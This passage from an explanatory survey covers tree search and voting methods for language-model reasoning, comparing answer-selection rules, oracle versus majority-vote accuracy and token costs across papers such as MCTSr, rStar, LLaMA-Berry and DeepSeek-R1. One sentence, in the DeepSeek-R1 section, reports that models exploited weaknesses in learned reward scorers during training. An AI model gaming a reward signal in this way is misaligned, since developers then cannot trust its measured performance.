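Some scores depend on the other answers in the tree, so a single new answer can change many values. When Zhang and colleagues tested LPC-MCTS, the search had no correct answers to check against, so it gave +1 to every finished solution that agreed with the current majority and −1 to the rest. Whenever the majority changed, it recalculated the values throughout the tree. If the model often writes the same wrong approach, that approach can become the majority, and the search then scores it as correct.

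### Picking the answer

A search over text usually has to return a complete solution, whereas a Go program only has to pick its next move. Hao and colleagues describe three ways for RAP to choose a solution. It can start at the question and follow the child with the highest value at each level, take the finished solution with the most visits, or take the path from the iteration with the highest reward. They found that the last method often worked best.

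These rules can return different answers from the same tree. Here is one for the pens problem, where the correct answer is $36:

```
Question
├─ A: 40 / 12 = 3.33 packs             value 0.5, 3 visits
│  ├─ A1: round up to 4 packs, $36     score 0.9, 1 visit
│  ├─ A2: 3.33 rounds to 3, $27        score 0.3, 1 visit
│  └─ A3: 3 full packs, 3 × 9 = $27    score 0.3, 1 visit
└─ B: each pen costs $0.75             value 0.7, 6 visits
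   └─ B1: 40 × 0.75 = $30              score 0.7, 6 visits
```

UCT with c = 1 produces these visit counts in nine iterations if the search finds the answers in the order A2, B1, A1, A3. The rules then give:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Follow the highest value from the question | $30 |
| Finished solution with the most visits | $30 |
| Path with the highest score | $36 |
| Majority vote, one vote per solution | $27 |
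| Majority vote, one vote per iteration | $30 |

The correct solution has the highest score, but its wrong siblings lower the value of step A, so a program that follows the highest values never reaches the correct solution. The result of a majority vote depends on whether repeated visits to the same solution count as additional votes.

Choosing the path with the highest score works here because the scorer rates A1 correctly. If it had overrated A2 at 0.95, the same rule would have returned $27, regardless of any further evidence about other solutions. RAP's success with the rule is easiest to understand in Blocksworld, where meeting every goal condition earns a large bonus. RAP also ran only ten or twenty iterations, too few for averages and visit counts to be very informative.

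MCTSr can also fail to return its best answer because it uses the same number to decide what to rewrite and what to return. In the earlier example, where a critique spoiled a correct answer, the value of the $36 answer fell from 80 to 55. If the tree had also held an answer with a grade of 60 and no rewrites, the program would have returned that one. The failed rewrite is a reason to stop rewriting the $36 answer, but it isn't evidence that $36 is wrong.

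For best-of-N with an imperfect scorer, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends a compromise between trusting the scorer and taking a vote, in which the program adds a term to the score that favors typical answers. It recommends tree search only when the scorer is at least 90% accurate, which is close to the threshold that Chen and colleagues found in their simulations.

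#### rStar's second model

Qi and colleagues tried existing ways of picking one solution from rStar's tree, but none reliably chose a correct one. They therefore kept every finished solution as a candidate and filtered the candidates with the second model's check. The program cuts each candidate at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through its steps, and the second model completes it. For each candidate that passes, the program multiplies the reward of its path by a confidence score for its final answer. It returns the candidate with the highest product.

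In the pens tree, suppose the second model is given step A, "40/12 = 3.33 packs". If it then rounds up, A1 passes and the two $27 solutions fail. If it is given step B instead, "each pen costs $0.75", it will probably multiply by 40 and confirm the wrong answer of $30. The check is good at catching mistakes in the hidden part of a solution, but a mistake in the visible part can lead the second model to the same wrong answer.

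A correct solution can also fail the second model's check. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a model has to find the product abc from the sums of each pair of numbers, and it correctly gets −120. One completion by the second model also reaches −120, but another, starting from the same text, makes an arithmetic error and gets −30, which would have counted against the correct solution.

Qi and colleagues also applied the check to ordinary samples, which shows how much the tree contributes. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for solutions from 128 separate samples and from rStar's tree with 32 iterations. In self-verification, the model that wrote the solutions also checks them.

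| Model and source of solutions | Majority vote | Self-verification | Second-model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, samples | 67.6% | 74.0% | 85.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B, tree | 74.4% | 75.5% | 85.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, samples | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, tree | 88.7% | 86.6% | 91.1% |

With a majority vote, the tree beat separate samples by about seven points on LLaMA3-8B and four on the instruction-tuned version. With the second model's check, those leads shrank to about half a point and one point, respectively. How the program picked its answer therefore mattered more than whether the solutions came from a tree. The tree and the separate samples did not use equal computation, since each rStar iteration can generate several steps and run several rollouts.

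Accuracy also depends on which second model checks the solutions. Qi and colleagues varied it while keeping LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as the writer. When LLaMA3-8B-Instruct checked its own solutions, accuracy was 88.8%, almost the same as the majority vote's 88.7%. Accuracy was 89.5% with LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct as the checker, 91.1% with Phi3 and 92.6% with GPT-4. A model that completes its own half-hidden solution tends to repeat what it wrote the first time, so agreement is weak evidence. It is also weak evidence when there are few possible answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the check raised LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's accuracy only from 71.5% to 71.6%.

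In the LLaMA-Berry paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed rules such as voting and rStar's check limit what their search can achieve, and they plan to train a model to choose the final answer. Their two results on MATH500 suggest how much a better choice could help. Majority voting scored 39.6%. If the higher result, 63.8%, counts a problem as solved when any answer in the tree is correct, then voting missed a correct answer in the tree on about a quarter of the problems.

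## What the reported gains measure and what they cost

LLaMA-Berry scored 39.6% on MATH500 by one measure and 63.8% by another, with the same model and 16 iterations in both cases. To compare such results, a reader needs to know how the researchers decided whether a problem was solved and how much computation they used on each one.

### Three kinds of accuracy

A search usually ends with several finished answers. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Accuracy by highest score is the share on which the scorer's top-ranked answer is correct. Oracle accuracy, which many papers write as pass@k for k answers, is the share on which at least one answer is correct. A vote or a scorer can choose an answer for a user who does not know the correct one. Oracle accuracy is the upper limit for any method of choosing among the same answers, because it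 does not depend on choosing the correct one.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, independently, and each attempt has a 30% chance of being right. All eight are wrong with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so at least one is right about 94% of the time. The user still has to choose among the eight answers without knowing which are right. The table shows how often different ways of choosing an answer would succeed, with ties broken at random.

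| How the answer is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt at random | 30% |
| Majority vote, if all wrong attempts give the same answer | 13% |
| Majority vote, if no two wrong attempts agree | 77% |
| A perfect scorer's pick | 94% |
| No choice, any correct answer counts (oracle) | 94% |

The 94% also depends on all the problems being equally hard. If the model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, its oracle accuracy is 30% however many times it tries. Real tests fall between these two cases.

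*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) compares a vote with best-of-N mathematically. Let Δ be the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer, measured as a difference between their probabilities in a single attempt. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

$$n_{\text{vote}} = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}, \qquad n_{\text{best-of-}N} = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta}$$

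answers. With a lead of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 600 answers for the vote and 60 for best-of-N. Best-of-N needs fewer because the correct answer only has to appear once, provided that the scorer recognises it. If Δ is zero or negative, as when all the wrong attempts agree in the example above, more samples do not rescue the vote.

### What MCTSr's results count

The 2024 MCTSr paper reported some of the largest gains of any tree search. Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA3-8B to compare MCTSr with a single answer and with one round of self-refine.

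| Test | Problems | One answer | One rewrite | MCTSr, 4 iterations | MCTSr, 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 74.07% | 86.96% | 93.03% | 96.66% |
| GSM-Hard | 1,319 | 25.47% | 33.36% | 39.88% | 45.49% |
| MATH | 5,000 | 24.36% | 35.74% | 47.14% | 58.24% |
| MATH, hardest level | 1,324 | 7.10% | 13.37% | 21.90% | 34.06% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 933 | 2.36% | 4.39% | 7.50% | 11.79% |

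The paper lists several conditions for stopping the search, such as reaching the iteration limit, reaching the maximum depth or producing repetitive answers. None of them involves the correct answer. But the released code also had a function called `check` that stopped the search early "if ground truth answer was reached", according to its README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *MCTSr* (2024). According to the README, users with enough computing power can switch the function off, but the search then takes a long time.

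The README does not state whether the published percentages came from runs with this rule, or how the program chose the answer it graded. If the published runs used the rule, the figures are probably close to oracle accuracy over the first attempt and up to eight rewrites. The rule would also prevent later critiques from replacing a correct answer. In the pens problem, the search would stop at $36, before the critique that led back to $30. Outside a test, the program has no correct answer to check against, so it cannot use this rule.

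Results from the LLaMA-Berry paper, which shares several researchers with the MCTSr paper, are a reason for caution. Its self-graded tree, which closely resembles MCTSr, solved 82.0% of GSM8K with eight iterations on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, almost 15 points below the 96.66% that MCTSr reached on an older model. One rewrite added about 13 points on GSM8K in the MCTSr paper but only about 7 in the LLaMA-Berry paper, where LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct went from 68.4% to 75.7%. The two papers used different prompts and search settings, so the gap does not prove that the stopping rule inflated MCTSr's scores.

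Even if these scores are oracle accuracy, solving 451 of the hardest MATH problems instead of 94 would mean that repeated rewriting often reaches a correct answer that the first attempt missed. The natural comparison would be the oracle accuracy of nine separate attempts, but the paper compares MCTSr with one answer and one rewrite instead. The "GPT-4 level" in its title is based on comparing the eight-iteration scores with published results for larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 97.1% on GSM8K and 73.4% on MATH.

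### LATS and an environment that knows the answer

LATS also stops when it succeeds, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They tested question answering on 100 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. Whenever the agent submitted an answer, it learned from the environment whether the answer was correct. They call this an "oracle setup" and chose it, following earlier work, to measure how well each method uses reliable feedback.

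With GPT-3.5 and up to 50 attempts per question, LATS solved 63% of the questions, or 71% when it tried to answer from memory before looking anything up. Both figures count a question as solved if any attempt was right. Feedback that an answer was wrong also improved later attempts, because it lowered the values along that path and prompted the model to write a reflection on the failure.

Gan and colleagues criticise this set-up in the MASTER paper. Their objection shows that 63% is not the accuracy a user would get. It matters less for comparing search methods, because the competitors received the same feedback. With the same set of actions as LATS, RAP solved 54% and Tree of Thoughts 39%. Taking the best of 250 separate ReAct attempts solved 42%. LATS therefore made better use of reliable feedback than repeated attempts did.

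LATS used many tokens, averaging 173,290 on the questions it answered correctly, compared with 176,500 for RAP and 210,215 for Tree of Thoughts. These averages leave out failed questions, on which a search runs until it reaches its limit.

On the programming benchmark HumanEval, LATS searched without learning whether any program was correct. The language model wrote up to four tests for each problem, and the search scored each program by the share of these tests it passed. After eight iterations, LATS submitted its highest-scoring program to the real tests, and 92.7% of these submissions passed. GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%, and Reflexion, which revises one program at a time using notes on its past failures, scored 91.0%. LATS solved about three more of the 164 problems than Reflexion.

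### LLaMA-Berry's solved rate

LLaMA-Berry reports the accuracy of a majority vote over k answers (major@k) and the accuracy of a reward model's pick (rm@k, or best-of-N). It calls both "solved rate", but its definition of that term, taken literally, describes oracle accuracy. The method reached 96.1% on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B and 16 iterations, and the paper lists this result as rm@16 in one comparison and as a solved rate in another.

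The table gives both measures for the older LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | 8 iterations, vote | 8 iterations, rm@8 | 16 iterations, vote | 16 iterations, rm@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.4% | 94.1% | 88.1% | 96.4% |
| GSM-Hard | 30.2% | 37.1% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| MATH500 | 35.2% | 56.4% | 39.6% | 63.8% |

A gap this large could come from a good scorer picking correct answers that are in the minority, or from counting a problem as solved if any of its answers is correct. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the GPQA result is unusually strong even though its science questions are far from the scorer's training data.

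The choice of measure also affects the paper's main comparisons, which use rm@k for LLaMA-Berry but a majority vote for the model without search. On OlympiadBench, for example, LLaMA-Berry scored 47.2% with eight iterations, while the model without search scored 24.8% with a vote over eight answers. Some of that difference comes from the search and some from replacing the vote with a trained scorer. On MATH500, where majority-vote results are available for both, LLaMA-Berry with eight iterations scored about five points higher than the model without search did with eight samples.

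### Paying for the search

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) estimate in *LiteSearch* that tree search often takes more than ten times the computation of greedy decoding. They attribute much of this to searches that use as much computation on a promising node as on a doubtful one. Ten times can be an underestimate. In tests of FETCH, which several of the same researchers worked on, the ordinary MCTS baseline used 59,000 tokens per problem on MATH.

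LiteSearch varies the number of children with the value v that a value model gives the node. If each child succeeded independently with probability v, all b children would fail with probability (1 − v)^b. LiteSearch sets a target probability a that at least one succeeds, solves for b, and divides by the node's depth d so that the tree does not grow too fast:

$$b = \min\left(\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-a)}{d\,\ln(1-v)}\right\rceil,\;10\right)$$

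With a target of 0.9, a first step valued at 0.9 gets one child, one valued at 0.5 gets four, and one valued at 0.2 gets the maximum of ten. At the second level, a step valued at 0.5 gets only two. The program always expands the node with the highest value and stops when a finished answer scores above 0.8. It keeps no visit counts, so it is only related to MCTS, but its results help test whether the gains from a guided tree search justify the tokens it uses.

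The table shows results on GSM8K. The weighted vote gives each answer a weight equal to its score from the same value model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, accuracy | Tokens per problem | Mixtral-8×7B, accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48.5% | 180 | 60.7% | 140 |
| Majority vote over 5 answers | 57.2% | 570 | 70.5% | 660 |
| Majority vote over 20 answers | 66.7% | 2,380 | 76.9% | 2,630 |
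| Weighted vote over 5 answers | 68.9% | 570 | 77.9% | 660 |
| Weighted vote over 20 answers | 77.0% | 2,380 | 84.3% | 2,630 |
| Beam search, 5 partial solutions | 75.6% | 1,890 | 80.1% | 2,220 |
| LiteSearch, several children at once | 75.7% | 590 | 82.3% | 550 |

With about 600 tokens, LiteSearch beat the weighted vote by almost seven points on Llama-3-8B and by about four on Mixtral. The weighted vote did slightly better than LiteSearch on both models when it combined more answers, but it used more tokens. On Mixtral it reached 83.0% with ten answers and 1,320 tokens, about 2.4 times as many as LiteSearch used, and on Llama-3-8B it took twenty answers and about four times as many tokens. On MATH500 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one greedy answer solved 28.0% of problems with 320 tokens, a weighted vote over ten answers solved 39.2% with 3,120, and LiteSearch solved 42.0% with 2,360 when it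 added one child at a time. A step tree can therefore beat independent samples on the same number of generated tokens, at least when it has a useful value model.

#### The cost of scoring

Those token counts leave out the value model. Wang and colleagues argue that producing one number is much less demanding than writing text. This is reasonable for elapsed time, since a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them in order. However, reading in parallel does not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

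Wei and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, warn that the gains in different papers are hard to compare because they mix together the size of the model, the cost of scoring and checking, and the hardware. They propose that researchers report each cost separately, along with the elapsed time, and estimate the computation as

$$C \approx 2P_wT_w + 2P_sT_s + C_v$$

where P is a model's number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it processes, w stands for the writer, s for the scorer, and C_v is the cost of outside checks such as running code. An 8-billion-parameter writer that produces 10,000 tokens needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. A 7-billion-parameter scorer that reads each of those tokens once adds about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ and nearly doubles the total. If it rereads earlier steps at every node, the scorer costs more than the writer. A majority vote avoids this expense altogether, so a token-for-token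 comparison with a scored search favours the search.

Scoring takes up a large share of the hardware. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used two of their four graphics processors for a 7-billion-parameter scorer. LLaMA-Berry used 16 processors for the writer and four for its much smaller scorer. Running 16 iterations on all 1,319 GSM8K problems took an hour and 25 minutes, or about 77 processor-seconds for each grade-school problem.

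Using fewer tokens does not always make the search faster. In their tests of LPC-MCTS, Zhang and colleagues cut tokens by 22% with one model and 42% with another, but the time per answer rose or fell by less than 7%.

### Searches that run out of tokens

In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave two tree searches budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 output tokens per problem. DPTS is a parallel version of MCTS that builds trees from reasoning steps. SSDP extends it by merging sibling steps whose meanings look similar and permanently dropping the unexplored children of the merged step. The table shows how often each search, using Llama-3.1-8B, produced a finished answer, right or wrong.

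| Test and method | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, DPTS | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| MATH500, SSDP | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, DPTS | 67.4% | 92.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K, SSDP | 94.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.6% |

With 3,000 tokens, DPTS returned nothing on 74% of the MATH500 problems. Wang and colleagues' greedy answers averaged 320 tokens on the same test. Llama-3.1 writes longer answers than the older model they used, but 3,000 tokens should still be enough for several complete attempts. DPTS used them on the upper levels of trees that could be 16 steps deep. Mahila and colleagues call this a cold start, because the search needs many finished solutions before its value estimates can guide it.

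More tokens helped DPTS mainly by letting it finish more problems. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, going from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens raised the share of MATH500 problems with a finished answer from 29.4% to 71.2%, and overall accuracy from 23.4% to 45.5%. Accuracy among the finished problems fell from about 80% to 64%, presumably because the problems that took longer to finish were harder.

SSDP, by contrast, reached answers quickly but used only about 2,000 tokens per problem at every budget, because it ran out of nodes to expand. On GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter model, this happened on 1,308 of 1,319 problems at the smallest budget, and SSDP solved only 23.7%. With the 8-billion-parameter model it solved 56.6%. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents different steps by similar numbers, so a fixed similarity threshold merges distinct ideas. A larger budget cannot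 recover the branches dropped by merging.

In the BG-MCTS paper, *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, standard MCTS with Llama-3.1-8B produced about 1,310 finished answers on the hardest MATH500 problems with 10,000 tokens per problem, and about 4,130 with 30,000. The share of those answers that were correct barely changed, from 65.6% to 66.5%. The share of problems solved rose from 33.3% to 43.0%, but if the search had learned from its earlier iterations, its later answers should also have been better. Answers did improve somewhat on the harder AIME problems, where the share that were correct rose from 11.3% to 15.7%.

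### Stopping a hopeless search

Some searches should stop before their budget runs out. The usual method is to stop when an answer scores above a threshold, as LiteSearch does. This saves a lot of computation on easy problems but none on hard ones, where no answer reaches the threshold. On a shared server, these long searches then delay other requests.

Kim and colleagues add a rule that stops the search when every open branch scores below a threshold. Their scorer rates each step between 0 and 1, and a solution's score is the product of its step scores, so adding a step can never raise it. If the steps so far have scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, their product is 0.24, and no continuation can reach a threshold of 0.3.

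The strict version of this rule stopped only about 5% of the searches on MATH500. Kim and colleagues found that a solution with a low score on its first step rarely recovered, so they relaxed the rule to ignore such branches when deciding whether a search could still succeed. They use the freed computation to run several iterations of other searches at once. To keep parallel iterations from all choosing the same branch, the selection rule counts iterations still in progress as visits. A child with three completed visits and one in progress counts as having four.

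Delay here is the time within which 99% of requests finish. The two stopping rules together cut it by a factor of about 1.5 on average compared with ordinary MCTS, but the rule for giving up contributed only a factor of 1.08 beyond the usual stopping rule. The full system cut delay by a factor of up to 2.83. Running iterations in parallel did not always help. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5-14B solved most problems in a few iterations, and the extra parallel work reduced the number of requests the server could handle by a fifth.

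| Method | MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B | AMC23, Llama-3.1-8B | AMC23, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 72.9% | 87.1% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| MCTS | 75.3% | 88.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| MCTS, stops on a good answer | 76.2% | 88.3% | 47.5% | 69.2% |
| Full system | 74.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The full system stayed within a point of MCTS on MATH500. On AMC23 one problem is worth 2.5 points, so the larger swings there are weak evidence. The rule for giving up relies on the scorer to identify hopeless problems correctly. If the scorer underrates an unusual but correct first step, the system abandons a problem it could have solved.

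### Equal compute

The same table is one of the few recent results in which MCTS beats beam search on both accuracy and token use. Kim and colleagues chose a beam of eight partial solutions to match MCTS's accuracy as closely as possible. Beam search still scored lower in all four tests, and in their separate measurement of token use it generated more tokens because it has to extend all eight solutions at each step, even after one has reached the answer. However, MCTS led by only 1.2 to 2.4 points on MATH500, and in Chen and colleagues' AlphaMath test a beam of three beat MCTS by 2.3 points in less than a quarter of the time. The size of the beam and the quality of the scorer probably matter more than the choice between the two methods.

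Kim and colleagues also state that MCTS with a scorer consistently beats best-of-N, but they did not test best-of-N. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi compared the two methods and found that they performed about equally, though best-of-N used far fewer tokens.

*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) compares MCTS with sampling N complete answers, and tries to give both the same amount of computation. That amount can be measured in steps written or in calls to the model. If a search makes 80 calls and each call writes one step of an eight-step solution, it writes as many steps as 10 complete answers, but the same number of calls would produce 80 complete answers. The experiment therefore treated any N between those two limits as a fair match for MCTS. It used the search settings that Feng and colleagues had recommended, on GSM8K and PrOntoQA.

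When a trained scorer chose among the samples, best-of-N performed about as well as MCTS. Near the lower limit of the fair range for N, where both methods write the same number of steps, best-of-N was sometimes slightly worse, but not significantly. With larger N in that range, it matched or beat MCTS. Because the lower limit is closer to equal tokens, the fairest reading is that the two methods tied. A tie still favours best-of-N because its samples can all run at once. Plain voting could not improve results on PrOntoQA, where the only possible answers are true and false.

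*Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025) uses a tree to choose the sequence of prompts for turning a written problem into an optimisation model. It compares the search with ordinary one-shot generation using the same number of candidates, but not the same number of tokens. With three tries per problem, at least one try was correct on 82 of 100 problems with the search and on 78 with one-shot generation. This is oracle accuracy, and a difference of four problems could be chance. The full search used 64,584 tokens on average. A version that searched on part of the data and reused the prompts it found used 19,595 tokens and reached almost the same best score.

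Trees of complete answers have a further problem, because each iteration is a round of self-refine. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that self-refine and Reflexion both did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It builds on an earlier study that compared seven strategies, including Tree of Thoughts, and counted both input and output tokens. That study found that self-consistency beat the others while using fewer tokens. Input tokens matter for methods like MCTSr, where the model reads an old answer and a critique before it writes a new answer. MCTSr might still beat repeated sampling where plain self-refine does not, because a tree can keep a correct answer that a bad critique would replace. To do so, it would have to gain more from the tree search than it loses by spending tokens on rewriting.

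### Models that reason at length

Most of these experiments used models that write a few hundred tokens and then answer. Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's R1 is a well-documented early example.

DeepSeek-R1's developers tried to train with MCTS but failed, partly because they could not get a value model to guide each step well enough. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training method that worked, which avoids judging unfinished reasoning. The model wrote 16 complete answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with a correct final answer and the right format. The developers did not use learned reward models in this training because they had seen models exploit such scorers' weaknesses. During training, the accuracy of R1-Zero, the first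 version, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024.

Search can still be useful during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that adding MCTS to this kind of reinforcement learning brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to an average of 62.95% on maths tests with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

#### Backtracking inside one answer

The trained model learned to do some of what a tree search does by itself. In one example from the R1 paper, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait" and goes back to the original equation to check its steps. Nobody had given the model a procedure for this, but training rewarded correct final answers, and going back sometimes led to them.

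In effect, the model follows one branch, judges it and returns to an earlier point, all in one text. It keeps no visit counts or values, and abandoned branches stay in the text, where they can influence what follows. But the model has learned from its results when to turn back, while a tree search uses a scorer and a formula to decide this.

R1 also reasons longer on harder problems. On competition problems from 2024, it solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, using fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which answers more directly, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, though 16 answers would use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1's average. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1's developers argue that independent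 samples cannot build on one another, so a model that rarely finds the solution will mostly repeat its mistakes. A tree search using GPT-4o might have done better than a vote, but it would have had to gain more than 60 points to match R1 on AIME.

#### How much is left for a tree to add

R1's long answers still sometimes follow a wrong idea to the end. On AIME 2024, it scored 79.8% with a single answer and 86.7% with a majority vote. At least one of 64 answers was correct on 90.0% of the problems. The developers conclude that majority voting or MCTS could complement long reasoning, but they report a result only for voting.

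The vote answered 26 of the 30 problems correctly (86.7%), and the 64 attempts included a correct answer for 27 (90.0%), so a better scorer could have gained only one more. To solve any others, a tree search would have to reach a solution that none of those separate attempts reached, which is possible if it can return to a good partial idea and develop it differently.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports a simpler way to use the tokens. It takes smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and compares their usual long reasoning with a prompt that makes them skip it and answer directly. With similar token budgets, many direct answers beat fewer long ones, and the advantage held as the number of samples grew. The final answer was chosen by majority vote or by the model's confidence, and oracle accuracy is reported only as an upper bound. The models have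 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger models or harder problems, but it shows that a long chain of thought can also be a poor use of tokens.

Voting now takes fewer tokens too. *ConSol* (2025) samples answers one at a time and stops when a statistical test shows that one answer is clearly ahead. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, it used 84.8% fewer tokens than a vote over 40 samples on AIME 2024 at medium effort and 86.2% fewer on GPQA Diamond at low effort, mostly with similar accuracy. Because it stops early on easy questions, it can take more than 40 samples on hard ones. On AIME 2024 at low effort, its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 80.0%, a gain of three problems, and was higher than the fixed vote's. A tree search around a reasoning model now has to beat this kind of adaptive vote.

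The most direct evidence that a tree can help such a model comes from AB-MCTS, which solved about five more of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with o4-mini than repeated sampling did. That test had two advantages that most problems lack: a program could check each answer against examples, and the search could use up to 250 calls per puzzle, each producing a complete chain of reasoning. R1's reasoning averages 8,793 tokens, so even a 32-iteration tree of complete answers would use more than 280,000 tokens on one problem before any critiques or scoring. A step tree would avoid rewriting whole answers, but it would require dividing that reasoning into steps and judging which of the model's changes of direction were worth following.
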